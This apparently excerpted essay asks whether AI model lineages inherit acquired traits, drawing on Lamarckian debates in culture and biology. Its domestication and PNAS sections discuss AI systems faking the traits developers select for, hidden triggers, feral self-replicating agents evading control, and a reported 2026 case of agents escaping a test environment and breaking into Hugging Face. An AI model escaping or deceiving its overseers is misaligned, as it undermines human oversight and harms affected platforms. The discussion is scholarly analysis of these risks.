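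Traits could still have passed through data. OpenAI's example answers come from people "or existing models", and the withdrawn update also learned from customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Apple has a stricter policy and states that it does not use its users' private data or their interactions to train its foundation models, which would block most of what a model could pick up in deployment.

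Apple's 2026 models support the case in a different way. Apple announced that all five models in its third generation "shared a common initial foundation" before it specialised them for different devices and uses, including a small model for phones and another for generating images. This looks like one germline with five bodies, though it doesn't show that Apple will build later models from the same foundation.

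### Where the analogy breaks down

A biological germline is a living line of cells that is copied in every generation. Some copies contain mutations, and selection favours some of the resulting variants over others. A developer stores a frozen base model, uses it for a while and then replaces it, without any of this copying, mutation or selection. *Machine Zygote* is closer to biology in this respect, because its simulated agents inherit from two parents and a fixed rule turns what they inherit into a body.

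The larger difference is in how a base is replaced. A new germ cell descends from an old one, whereas a new base often starts from random weights. Pope described leading developers as training each new AI from scratch, and Apple told developers at its 2026 conference that its on-device model had been "rebuilt from the ground up". If that means, as it appears to, that Apple trained the model from scratch, the old weights left no descendants. Only the training text, the software and the engineers' knowledge pass from one base to the next. A base can therefore be the germline of one family of assistants, but not of a developer's models over many years.

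Freezing the base makes the barrier firmer than Weismann's while that base is in use, since mutations cannot accumulate in a file that nobody changes. The barrier matters less when the developer builds a new base, because acquired traits can then enter through the training text. According to Apple's technical report, for example, the company used a captioning model to write descriptions for more than five billion images, included synthetic text in the later stages of pretraining, and used language models to help extract and filter web pages.

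Apple trained the smaller of its two 2025 models on about 14 trillion tokens, then turned it into a larger model and trained that further. It then repeated the last tenth of the small model's training with the larger model as the teacher, so the finished base model had learned from a descendant of its own earlier version. Returning to a stored checkpoint fits the germline view, but Apple did it to pass on something a later model had learned.

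The outside influence can also come from another company. According to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), Apple's vice-president for AI, Amar Subramanya, said four of the five new models were "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models". Apple's executives insisted that they used none of the models Google deploys to its customers. Both statements can be true because distillation doesn't require copying weights. Preserving Apple's old checkpoints unchanged would not have kept Gemini's traits out of the new models.

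The word "base" can also mislead, because developers increasingly put instruction-like material, such as worked problems with answers, into the later stages of pretraining. Many public models with "base" in their names have had some. Thinking Machines Lab ran its main reinforcement-learning experiments on a Llama model partly because the Qwen developers had pretrained their models on data that improves mathematical performance. That made it harder to tell what a Qwen model learned from reinforcement learning and what it already knew.

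A developer could thus turn an acquired trait into an inherited one by moving the same examples from post-training into pretraining. The accounting company might find Wren 1's example answers useful enough to add them, with their apologies, to the text for its next base. Every assistant made from that base would then tend to apologise from the start, even though the company never built on Wren 1's weights and froze the new base on the day it was finished.

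Finally, a base model stays frozen only as long as its developer chooses. An animal cannot choose to pass on the muscle it has built, but a developer can merge an adapter into the base model in an afternoon, and may have good reasons to. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) studies populations in which the working models are themselves the parents, because people retrain models on one another's outputs or average their weights. In its experiments, merging language models that had specialised in different tasks produced models that outperformed every parent. If that holds for commercial models, developers will sometimes get better results by breeding from the working models, the soma, than by going back to the base.

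None of this refutes the narrower claim that some developers keep a base model unchanged when they train assistants from it. But it does mean that the claim is about each developer's practice and has to be checked separately for each one.

### How to check whether a base is sequestered

A base model finished before an assistant's training began cannot contain anything that assistant acquired. To show that the base model has not changed since, the developer could publish its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single weight. Each release would then need a training record with the hashes of its starting checkpoint and any initial adapter. An auditor could confirm that the hashes match without seeing the weights.

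For a new base model, the auditor would also need to know what the pretraining text contained, including which parts earlier models wrote, filtered or graded. Post-training records should give the same details about the post-training data, including any reused examples.

Outsiders could sometimes use the weights to check whether a new assistant was trained from the base or from its predecessor. Suppose the accounting company publishes Wren Base, Wren 1 and Wren 2, and that it used one rank-16 adapter for each round of training. If it trained both assistants from the base, each of Wren 2's adapted matrices should differ from Wren Base's by a matrix of rank at most 16, and from Wren 1's by one of rank up to 32. If it merged Wren 1's adapter and trained Wren 2 on top of the result, the difference should have rank up to 32 from Wren Base and at most 16 from Wren 1. Rounding in the saved files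 would blur the result a little.

This check would miss a company that kept training Wren 1's adapter, because the ranks would look the same as for two siblings. It also wouldn't work for models that developers fine-tuned in full. Identical input and output layers in two releases would suggest a common ancestor, but they wouldn't distinguish siblings from a parent and child, because the result in *What Broke & Why* implies that either pair could match in those layers if made with adapters.

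A laboratory could also train a harmless and very unusual habit into one release, such as a preference for an obscure synonym, and keep that release's outputs and training examples away from its successor. If the successor has the habit anyway, either the weights were not separate or some data got through. If it doesn't, the experiment rules out inheritance only of that habit under those conditions, which is about as much as Weismann could conclude from his mice.

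## The case that "Lamarckian" misdescribes culture, technology and AI

Farmer and Belin expected artificial organisms to inherit acquired traits because they thought human culture already worked that way. Biologists, economists and philosophers have argued about that premise for decades. They mostly agree that people learn things, that others learn those things from them, and that knowledge accumulates much faster than genes change. They disagree about whether this amounts to inheriting acquired traits. The answer depends on a distinction between genes and bodies, which is hard to draw in a society and harder in a language model.

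### Teaching and guided variation

Chess players' children are not born knowing the rules, but their parents can teach them. Because people can pass on what they have learned in this way, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the immunologist Peter Medawar called cultural change Lamarckian. Many social scientists have used the word too, and *Dismantling Lamarckism* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) lists Friedrich Hayek, Herbert Simon, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter among them. According to the wiki article *Memetic Lamarckism*, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who later co-wrote *Evolvable AI*, also used it in 1999.

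In 1985 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who model cultural change mathematically, described a more specific process that they called guided variation. People try different ways of doing something, keep the one that works best by their own standards, and pass it on. Suppose ten farmers in a village of a hundred sow early, which gives better harvests, and twenty more switch after experimenting with sowing dates. If all the farmers have the same number of children, and the children copy their parents, the share who sow early will rise from 10 to 30 per cent in the next generation without any selection among farmers.

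Boyd and Richerson thought Lamarckian effects were probably important in culture. In *Darwinism, Memes, and Creativity* (2005), Kronfeldner accepts that guided variation sets culture apart from biological evolution, but argues that inheritance isn't what guides the variation. Even if the farmers experimented haphazardly, what they passed on was better than average because they had already discarded their failures, whereas mutations enter a population untested.

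The search for new ideas can be guided too. Ignaz Semmelweis spent years testing hypotheses before finding that hand washing prevented childbed fever, while Alexander Fleming came across penicillin without looking for it. Kronfeldner argues that people working on a problem use much the same knowledge to come up with ideas as they do to judge them, which makes useful ideas more likely to occur. In standard Darwinian theory, an organism's need for a mutation does not make that mutation more likely.

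Even so, Kronfeldner does not think culture changes in the way Lamarck described. In Lamarck's theory, a species changes because all its members respond alike to their circumstances, whereas cultural change comes from shifts in the mix of practices. Some Germans drive and others cycle, for example, and the proportions shift as people make choices. *Lost in Translation*, an article in the American Journal of Economics and Sociology, argues the opposite, that societies change mainly by transformation rather than by sorting among variants.

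### Ideas as genes

The philosopher David Hull raised a more basic objection in 1982. Biologists distinguish an organism's genotype, its complete set of genetic instructions, from its phenotype, the organism, including its behaviour, that develops from those instructions in a particular environment. Offspring inherit an acquired trait only if a change in the parent's phenotype alters the genotype that the parent passes on. Hull argued that ideas correspond to genes, not to bodily traits. On this view, a pupil who learns an idea from a teacher receives a copy of something like a gene, and no change in a phenotype has altered a genotype.

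Hull thought ideas spread more like an infection. In *Social Evolution is Lamarckian* (2011), Hodgson gives the example of a dog that catches fleas and passes some to another dog. The fleas are acquired and passed on, but no biologist would call this Lamarckian inheritance. Hodgson and Knudsen conclude that anyone who uses the term needs a way to tell inheritance from contagion, and that this requires something like the distinction between genotype and phenotype. They challenge their opponents to find a definition that doesn't need this distinction.

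Developmental systems theory, which some biologists and philosophers hold, offers a possible answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory counts as inherited any resource that reliably recurs in each generation, affects development and helps to explain why offspring resemble their parents. Fleas would usually fail this test. The microbes that a mother transmits to her young might pass it, and the encyclopedia mentions them as a possible case of Lamarckian inheritance. Hodgson and Knudsen's distinction is therefore a reasonable way to exclude contagion, but probably not the only one.

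Hodgson and Knudsen explain what real Lamarckian inheritance would involve by imagining economists and organisation theorists who visit a planet where giraffe-like animals have longer necks in every generation. The visitors decide that the animals are Lamarckian, but biologists on Earth object that if calves started where their parents left off, they would also inherit rheumatism and failing eyesight. A calf with a neck as long as its mother's would also not fit in her womb.

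The calves must instead inherit a tendency to grow a long neck. Ordinary giraffes inherit that too, so Hodgson and Knudsen also require that the parent's long neck strengthen the instructions for growing long necks, and that the parent pass on the strengthened instructions. They doubt that any natural process could do this reliably. It would have to change only the instructions responsible for one trait, and a mistake might produce bigger feet instead. This is similar to Weismann's objection to inherited scars.

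Hodgson and Knudsen then apply the test to culture, treating habits as the genotype and behaviour as the phenotype. Suppose a baker discovers a better way to knead and practises until it becomes a habit. An apprentice watches, copies the movements and forms the same habit. The apprentice copied the baker's behaviour, and could have done so even if the baker had been trying it for the first time. The baker's behaviour also changed the baker's own habit, which looks Lamarckian, but Hodgson and Knudsen call this link a "causal cul-de-sac" because it plays no part in what the apprentice inherits.

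This seems too strong. Hodgson acknowledges that the link preserves the baker's ability to repeat the behaviour, and a craft that takes months to learn can spread only if somebody keeps repeating it. The habit therefore makes it much more likely that the apprentice will have something to copy, even though it does not determine what the apprentice copies on a given morning.

Hodgson accepts that acquired behaviour can alter social habits and routines, and considers the word "Lamarckian" in this context "misleading rather than strictly wrong". Grimoult goes further in *L'hérédité de l'acquis, une hypothèse fausse mais récurrente (1958–2018)*, treating the inheritance of acquired traits as a refuted hypothesis that keeps returning in the study of biology and culture.

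### Copying instructions and copying products

In 1999, the psychologist Susan Blackmore offered a way to sort these cases in her work on memes, units of culture that spread by copying. She asked whether people copy the instructions for making something or the finished product.

Suppose a knitter follows a printed pattern for a jumper but makes the sleeves too long, and friends like the result. The next knitter will reproduce the long sleeves, along with any dropped stitches, if she copies the jumper, but not if she works from the pattern. Blackmore considered Lamarckian inheritance possible only when people copy the product. Changes to a particular product are not passed on when people copy the instructions.

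Someone could also write the longer sleeves into the pattern. The change would then have passed from the product to the instructions, the step Hodgson and Knudsen consider essential. They find direct copying of the jumper less convincing because it leaves the genotype unidentified. If the genotype is the knitter's DNA, the Weismann barrier applies and the sleeves have not affected that DNA. If the genotype is something cultural, Blackmore's supporters have to identify it before they can show that an acquired trait has entered it.

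People can agree on everything that happened in the knitting example and still disagree about whether to call it Lamarckian. Someone who treats the pattern as the genotype will see the long sleeves as an acquired trait. Hull could instead treat the idea of long sleeves as the genotype and see only the copying of a new idea.

Gabora and Kauffman (2016), in *Toward an Evolutionary-Predictive Foundation for Creativity*, use a simpler criterion. A process is Lamarckian if it transmits acquired traits across generations, regardless of how purposeful the change was. If an animal were wounded and its offspring inherited the wound, that would be Lamarckian, even though the wound was accidental and had no benefit. A designer baby would instead be an example of directed evolution.

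This criterion separates the claim that acquired traits are inherited from the claim that change is purposeful, which writers on culture often combine. Frozen Evolution's *New memes can emerge both randomly and in a targeted way*, for example, bases its case for Lamarckian mechanisms in culture on purposeful problem-solving. Gabora and Kauffman's criterion would also require the solution to be passed on. Their example of an inherited wound would fail Koonin and Wolf's stricter test, which requires the change to be adaptive. Gabora and Kauffman's brief definition also does not explain how to exclude a mother dog that gives her puppies fleas.

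Gabora and Kauffman focus on transmission for a practical reason. An individual can acquire thousands of traits in a lifetime, some of them instantly, while natural selection works over generations. If offspring inherited all those acquired traits, the changes would overwhelm the effects of natural selection, which would no longer explain much about how the population changed.

Hodgson and Knudsen draw nearly the opposite lesson. Many changes to a body are injuries or wear, so a lineage that inherited them indiscriminately would deteriorate. Only selection could explain how a lineage came to inherit mainly the useful ones. Both arguments could be right about animals, since acquired traits could account for most of the change in a lineage while selection determined whether that change was useful. Hodgson and Knudsen's argument is weaker for culture, because people usually discard many of their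 failures before anyone copies them.

### Where the line falls in a language model

The distinction between genotype and phenotype is harder to apply to language models. *Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) lists several human attributes that AI systems lack, including a "schism between vehicle and replicator", a separation between the body and what it reproduces. A model's weights produce its behavior, and a developer can also copy them to make its successor.

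If the weights are both the inherited material and the working body, "acquired" no longer separates changes to the body from changes to the inherited material. Training Wren 1 to apologise changes both at once, so no trait begins in the body and then has to pass into the germline. The tendency to apologise resembles a mutation as much as it resembles a weightlifter's muscle. Organisms without a separate germline raise the same difficulty.

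The inherited material could instead be the code, the data and the training recipe. The weights would then be the soma, which the company grows afresh from those instructions. If it trains Wren 2 from Wren 1's weights, it copies the product rather than the instructions, and by Blackmore's test the apologies could be a Lamarckian inheritance. Hodgson and Knudsen would call the inheritance Lamarckian only if the apologies had entered the recipe, which would happen if the company added Wren 1's answers to its training data.

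Biologists might prefer to call the weights the genotype and the model's behaviour the phenotype. Müller and colleagues imply something like this when they call the evaluation of complex AI systems "phenotypic". On this reading, reinforcement learning comes close to what Hodgson and Knudsen thought so unlikely. When the model's answer earns a reward, training changes the weights to make similar answers more likely. The behaviour thus strengthens the instructions that produced it, and anyone who copies the weights passes on the strengthened instructions.

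Hodgson and Knudsen doubted that this could happen without a one-to-one match between traits and instructions. Training a neural network needs no such match, because the software can calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the score and adjust all the weights at once. But training is not perfectly selective, so a company that rewards helpful answers about menus may also strengthen the model's habit of apologising.

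| Inherited material | Body | Wren 1's apologies, if Wren 2 starts from its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The same weights | A change to both at once, so "acquired" has no clear contrast |
| Code, data and recipe | Weights | A feature of the body, copied directly |
| Weights | Behaviour | A behaviour that training has written into the inherited material |

These descriptions all fit the same two files, so we cannot tell whether Wren 2 will apologise by choosing among them. Hodgson and Knudsen are right that "Lamarckian" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the genotype. For a particular model, it is clearer to say what the developer copied and what had changed it before copying.

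Estep applies the word to an earlier stage, pretraining. People acquire ways of using language during their lives, and the words and combinations they use often are common in the training text. Pretraining builds those patterns into the model. Estep considers this analogous to Lamarckian inheritance, with the model inheriting what people have learned.

The Lamarckian analogy works if it requires only that acquired traits be transmitted. In Blackmore's terms, pretraining copies products, since the model learns from what people wrote and not from their brains. It also reproduces Hodgson and Knudsen's cul-de-sac, because a phrase has the same effect on training whether the writer used it habitually or tried it once. The parents are people, so a model would be Lamarckian in Estep's sense even if its developer never reused an older model's weights or outputs. This can be true even if the base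 model is frozen and nothing later assistants learn is added to it.

Estep adds that pretraining "loosely fulfills" the definition of the Baldwin effect, because what people learned becomes something like innate knowledge in the model. This stretches the term too far. In the Baldwin effect, what is learned is never itself inherited, but pretraining puts learned patterns directly into the weights, so Estep's Lamarckian comparison fits better.

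### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper for *Philosophical Studies*, Boudry and Friederich focus on who decides which variants reproduce rather than on how traits are passed on. They respond to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued in 2023 that natural selection would make AI systems selfish and power-seeking. Hendrycks used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some kinds survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents in ways that affect this success.

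Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet these conditions, but so do pet dogs. Breeders have often selected dogs for obedience and low aggression, killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from reproducing. This severe selection produced something close to the opposite of selfishness.

They describe such differences using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, in which populations can be more or less typical of Darwinian evolution along several dimensions. These include how sharply a population separates germline from soma, how accurate copying is, and how far success reflects an individual's own features rather than luck. AI development is untypical partly because developers borrow from one another's systems, which tangles the lines of descent, and because they can redesign a system in one large step instead of many small ones.

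Boudry and Friederich consider direction by intelligent agents the most important of these differences. Engineers can direct both variation, by choosing what to change, and selection, by choosing what to keep. Selection matters more, because even random changes can produce docile animals if the breeder keeps only the docile ones. On this view, knowing who selects a lineage's members and what those selectors want helps predict its character much more than knowing whether it has a germline.

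The usual test of domestication is whether people control reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems qualify more fully because people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

Domesticated systems are not necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich also accept that an intelligent system might work out which traits its developers were selecting for and fake them. They reply that a system with selfish motives to hide must already be selfish, so the pretence cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to explain it, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without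 the developers noticing and selecting against it.

That reply is a fair criticism of Hendrycks, but it does not rule out selfishness that comes from training. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe by other routes. Gabora and Kauffman's point about speed suggests another limit. If training changes a model much more than the developer's choice among finished candidates does, then controlling reproduction gives the developer less control over the model's traits than a dog breeder gets. The developer then also has to control what the model learns.

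Boudry and Friederich's reassurance depends on AI systems not going feral. Feral systems would copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money, and blind selection could then favour the traits Hendrycks fears. Intelligent systems might also plan their own evolution, which would end human control without making selection blind.

### The exchange in PNAS

*Evolvable AI* criticised the comparison with domestication as too reassuring. Boudry answered in an online essay and then in a shorter commentary in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), which published it with a reply by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. Both sides distinguish controlled breeding from unsupervised competition, which they consider dangerous. They disagree about how secure human control of AI is and how close humans have come to losing it.

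Müller and colleagues object that the domestication view assumes central control, whereas the decentralised copying of open models "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that domestication has seldom had a central authority. Thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs without a common plan, and often without conscious intent. They wanted different things, so they bred for different traits. Boudry argues that a similar variety of aims makes it less likely that AI systems will all converge on selfishness.

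The history supports Boudry's claim that selection by many breeders is still breeding. But unconscious selection can also spread traits that nobody wanted, and Müller and colleagues point out that later users may undo the first developer's work. A company may select for docility, then a platform for engagement and a criminal for the ability to evade filters. Boudry considers this a harm caused by people, like the design of addictive cigarettes, rather than blind evolution. This view is right about who is to blame, but that doesn't make the resulting system safer.

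Boudry also rejects Müller and colleagues' warning that selecting AI for cognitive ability, unlike selecting cows for milk, could weaken human control. He points to chess programs, which have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. He thinks a drive for self-preservation has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs are a weak test because they can only play chess. Commenters on *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry's response to the published reply, raised a more relevant case. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Blind selection had not bred those agents to escape, so the incident does not undermine Boudry and Friederich's criticism of Hendrycks. But it shows that a system can evade human controls without the long evolutionary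 history that Boudry considers necessary for selfish drives.

The two sides of the argument about deception are partly addressing different problems. Müller and colleagues wrote that deceptive abilities and hidden triggers make it harder for people to tell which systems are safe. Boudry answers that a language model has no interests for its deception to serve. A moth's false eyespots help its genes to spread, but a deployed model's future does not depend on whether it fools anyone. On this view, apparent deception is an imitation of human behaviour in the training text, and laboratories train it away when they find it. Boudry may be right about motives, but a misleading answer causes the same problem for a breeder who relies on tests, whether it comes from self-interest or imitation.

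Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that judging complex systems only by their behaviour carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. But breeders could watch a few puppies grow up before breeding from them. A developer can deploy identical copies of a model to millions of people at once, so a rare fault that testing missed can appear in many places before anyone corrects it.

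Both sides discuss the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that modify themselves, when debating how close AI is to escaping its breeders. The system picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to create a new version, and tests whether it is better. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards open competition. Boudry replies that the system's human designers chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. The new agents inherit changes made to their parents' code, so the lineage could pass Gabora and Kauffman's test for Lamarckian inheritance and still count as domesticated.

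Müller and colleagues had also asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, whereas people have controlled AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread them. They said they meant that the possible routes to such a pandemic were known beforehand and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped all the routes, and expects feral AI to be similarly hard to foresee.

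He is also wary of their appeal to the precautionary principle, which he thinks gives too little weight to the benefits of a new technology. His examples include opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of more harmful fossil fuels, and the suspension of a COVID-19 vaccine over blood clots that the disease caused more often. He accepts that a narrower principle might apply to irreversible catastrophes, and supports the proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

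Boudry nevertheless expects someone to release such agents eventually, by accident or on purpose. He agrees with Müller and colleagues that imperfect control would select for the best evaders, but he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. He argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. He acknowledges that humans are an exception, because they drove several species of large animals to extinction. He thinks feral AI would be less likely to do the same because people would have defenses those animals lacked, including domesticated AI systems working for them.

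## How firm the barrier between body and germline is in living things

Acquired traits mostly stay out of the germline in mice and people, but this is much less true of life as a whole. People arguing about AI lineages usually assume that it holds for biology in general. Bacteria have no body separate from their reproductive cells, and plants, fungi and some animals set reproductive cells aside late or never. Even in animals that separate them early, some molecules seem to get from the body into eggs and sperm.

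The exceptions differ in whether they are random or suit the circumstances that caused them, and in whether they have to cross a barrier between body and germline or occur in organisms without one. Their implications for AI depend on the kind of exception.

### Organisms that set no early germline aside

A fruit fly sets aside its future germ cells within the first few hours of development, and a mouse does so about a week after fertilisation. From then on, the mouse will not pass a mutation in one of its muscle cells to its offspring.

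In flowering plants, by contrast, the stem cells at the tip of a shoot make leaves and wood, often for years, before some of their descendants make flowers. A mutation in one of those stem cells can spread through a branch and end up in its pollen and seeds. Peach trees occasionally grow a branch of nectarines in this way. Sponges also turn body cells into germ cells, making sperm from the cells that pump water and trap food.

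Corals provide some of the best evidence that animals can pass such mutations to their offspring too. A colony of elkhorn coral grows by budding and can live for centuries, so its cells have time to mutate. In *Inheritance of somatic mutations by animal offspring* (2022), Vasquez Kuntz and colleagues found that larvae carried mutations that had arisen in the parent colony's body.

These mutations are acquired traits in the loose sense that they arise during the individual's life. But they arise by chance, regardless of what the coral needs. Natural selection can still sort such mutations before they reach the next generation. It can act among a tree's branches as it does among trees, because a branch with a harmful mutation may grow badly and flower less, so the tree passes on fewer copies of the mutation.

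Plants also pass on epigenetic differences, which are differences in gene activity that leave the DNA sequence unchanged. One common kind is methylation, in which a cell attaches small chemical tags to its DNA, often switching a gene off. *Epigenetically facilitated mutational assimilation* (Danchin, Pocheville and colleagues, 2018) describes lines of thale cress that differ in height and flowering time because of their methylation. These differences lasted at least eight generations. Methylation also accounts for a form of toadflax with unusual, radially symmetrical flowers, which botanists had known since Linnaeus and could easily have taken for a genetic mutant.

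### Bacteria that store pieces of viruses

The CRISPR-Cas immune system, which Koonin and Wolf consider genuinely Lamarckian, adds each new fragment of viral DNA to a row of earlier ones in the bacterium's genome. Koonin and Wolf point out that even closely related bacteria carry different fragments, so the rows don't form a long family history of infections. A fragment has to match the virus closely to work, so a single mutation can make it useless. Selection favours cells with a working copy while the virus is around, but once the virus disappears, nothing preserves the fragment and it soon decays. Even the clearest case of Lamarckian inheritance thus depends on natural selection to maintain what the cell acquired.

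Other bacterial processes meet only part of the Lamarckian standard. For instance, some bacteria mutate faster under stress. The environment triggers these mutations, and they may help the population survive, but they are not directed at the genes that would solve the problem. Koonin and Wolf call this quasi-Lamarckian.

Koonin and Wolf also describe a system in animals that resembles CRISPR. Animal genomes contain transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can copy or move themselves to new places in the genome and cause damage where they insert. Fragments of these elements accumulate in particular regions of the genome, and germ cells use them to make small RNA molecules called piRNAs, which silence any matching element. In their view, this appears to meet all their criteria for Lamarckian inheritance. Because it happens within the germline and nothing has to come from the body, an animal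 can inherit an acquired defence even with an intact Weismann barrier.

### Worms that pass on avoidance of a pathogen

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* sets its germline aside very early in development, so anything an adult worm learned would have to cross the barrier between body and germline to appear in its grandchildren.

Moore, Kaletsky and Murphy (2019), in *Piwi/PRG-1 Argonaute and TGF-β mediate Transgenerational Learned Pathogenic Avoidance*, reported that worms can pass a learned avoidance of harmful bacteria to their descendants. Worms that have never met PA14, a strain of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, are attracted to it, although it can kill them within days. After some hours on it, they learn to stay away. To test this, the experimenters put spots of PA14 and harmless laboratory bacteria on a plate, release 50 to 200 worms, and count how many end up at each.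 They calculate a choice index by subtracting the number on PA14 from the number on the harmless bacteria and dividing by the total. If 70 out of 100 worms choose the harmless bacteria and 30 choose PA14, the index is 0.4. If the numbers are reversed, it is −0.4.

Moore and colleagues kept worms in the last stage before adulthood on PA14 for 24 hours. They then dissolved the worms in bleach, which the eggs inside them survive, and raised the eggs on harmless bacteria. The offspring avoided PA14 as adults, based on 177 test plates, and so did the next three generations. The fifth generation was attracted to PA14 again. Training either the father or the mother was enough to pass on the avoidance.

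The grandchildren provide stronger evidence of inheritance than the children, because the children were already inside their mothers during training and may have encountered the bacteria directly.

Worms do not pass on everything they learn, however. Four hours on PA14 taught the mothers to avoid it but had no effect on their offspring. Mothers also learned to avoid another pathogen, *Serratia marcescens*, but their offspring did not avoid it, even when the mothers had been trained for 40 hours.

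Later work by the same laboratory suggests why. PA14 makes a small RNA called P11 when it grows on a warm surface. In *Molecular requirements for C. elegans transgenerational epigenetic inheritance of pathogen avoidance* (Kaletsky, Moore and colleagues, 2025), worms fed on harmless bacteria engineered to make P11 also avoided PA14, and so did their descendants. P11 had not made the worms ill. In *A natural bacterial pathogen of C. elegans uses a small RNA*, Sengupta, St. Ange and colleagues (2024) found a similar RNA in a pathogen that lives with the worms in the wild. Part of that RNA matches part of one of the worm's own genes.

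This makes "learned" slightly misleading. A molecule in the worm's food sets off changes in gene activity that the worm's descendants inherit. The worm's nervous system does not seem to pass its experience to the eggs. This inheritance looks a little like infection, to which Hull compared culture, except that the descendants receive a useful response instead of a parasite.

### Replications that disagreed

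In *Reported transgenerational responses to Pseudomonas aeruginosa in Caenorhabditis elegans are not robust*, Gainey, Shubin and Hunter (2025) at Harvard tried to repeat the worm experiment but could not reliably detect avoidance beyond the first generation of offspring. Trained worms clearly avoided PA14. Their offspring avoided it in three of the eight tests that included them. The second generation avoided it in one test out of nine, and in that test the first generation had not.

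They also used a fluorescent protein to measure the activity of *daf-7*, a gene that Moore and colleagues had linked to the inherited behaviour. The children of trained worms had raised activity in all 21 experiments. The grandchildren had it in four, all at 25 °C, where differences between the groups varied more and could go in either direction. Changing the temperature, the lighting and the source of the bacteria did not produce a reliable effect in the grandchildren, even when the bacteria came from the original laboratory.

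Kaletsky and colleagues blamed the method. In their own tests, they put sodium azide, which paralyses worms, on each spot to keep each worm at the first one it reached. In most of the Harvard tests, the researchers left out the azide and chilled the plates at the end instead. A worm could then visit PA14, learn to avoid it and leave, all within the hour. When Kaletsky and colleagues omitted the azide themselves, untrained worms appeared to avoid PA14, with an index of about 0.4, which would make inherited avoidance hard to detect. They also suspected that the Harvard bacteria had not made enough P11.

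Neither explanation is complete. Gainey and colleagues did use azide in four of their nine tests, and the grandchildren showed no avoidance in any of them. They argued that their bacteria must have made P11, because without it even the children would not have avoided PA14. MacNeil (2025) points out in *Twists and turns in the story of learned avoidance* that nobody knows whether a low level of P11 could affect the children but not the grandchildren, and Gainey and colleagues did not measure the level.

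A third laboratory then got a positive result. Akinosho, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Independent validation of transgenerational inheritance of learned pathogen avoidance in Caenorhabditis elegans*, used azide and followed the original method fairly closely. Across four rounds of experiments, untrained worms had an index of about −0.4. The children and grandchildren of trained worms both avoided PA14 significantly more, though less than the trained worms themselves did. Akinosho and colleagues did not test later generations.

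The effect probably reaches the grandchildren under the right conditions, but the claim that it lasts four generations rests on one laboratory's work. Gainey and colleagues argue that the effect is unlikely to matter much in nature because ordinary differences between laboratories can hide it. Kaletsky and colleagues reply that several strains of worm and several species of *Pseudomonas* share the mechanism, which suggests that the effect does matter. Settling this will probably take experiments in conditions closer to the rotting fruit where the worms live.

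### Mice whose fathers learned to fear a smell

Brian Dias and Kerry Ressler published the best-known mammalian experiment in 2014. The review *Transgenerational Epigenetic Inheritance of Traumatic Experience in Mammals* describes how male mice repeatedly received mild electric shocks over three days while they smelled acetophenone. The mice became unusually sensitive to the smell, and so were their children and grandchildren, who had never received a shock. Other smells had no such effect. In the sperm, the gene for a receptor that detects acetophenone was less methylated than usual.

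If true, this result is remarkable because it implies that a signal about one particular smell travelled all the way from a mouse's nose to its testes.

The psychologist Gregory Francis argued later in 2014 that the results of the mouse experiments were too consistent. Small experiments often miss real effects. If each of ten experiments has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. Researchers who report an unbroken run of successes may therefore have left out some failures or chosen their analyses after seeing the data. Francis used the reported results to estimate the chance that all the mouse experiments would succeed, and found it improbably low.

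Francis's method also has a problem, as Discover noted. He had published six such analyses, all of which found the papers suspicious. If he had checked many more and reported only the worst, some would look bad by chance. This objection is fair, but it makes his criticism less certain without making the original evidence stronger, so new data are more useful than either argument.

Liff, Ayman and colleagues (2026), in *Fear conditioning biases olfactory sensory neuron frequencies across generations*, gave mice a shock together with one of three smells. Control mice got the same smells and shocks a minute apart, so that the smell did not predict the shock. The researchers then counted the nerve cells in the nose that respond to each of two of the smells. The conditioned mice had 33 per cent more cells that respond to acetophenone than the controls did, and 39 per cent more that respond to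 lyral, a floral scent. Their offspring had 36 and 27 per cent more, respectively. The fathers left before the pups were born, so they could not have taught them anything.

The offspring did not avoid the smell, though. They spent as much time near it as the offspring of control mice did. Subtler differences were inconsistent. Compared with the controls' offspring, they moved around more when the father had learned to fear lyral and less when he had learned to fear propanol, the third smell. With acetophenone there was no difference.

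This supports the more surprising half of the original claim, that a father's experience can alter his offspring's noses, but it does not show that they inherit his fear. Even in the fathers, the extra nerve cells lasted longer than the avoidance, which had largely gone by six weeks, while the cells were still there after nine. Liff and colleagues tested only one generation of offspring, so their results do not show whether grandchildren are affected.

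### What gets through in mammalian sperm

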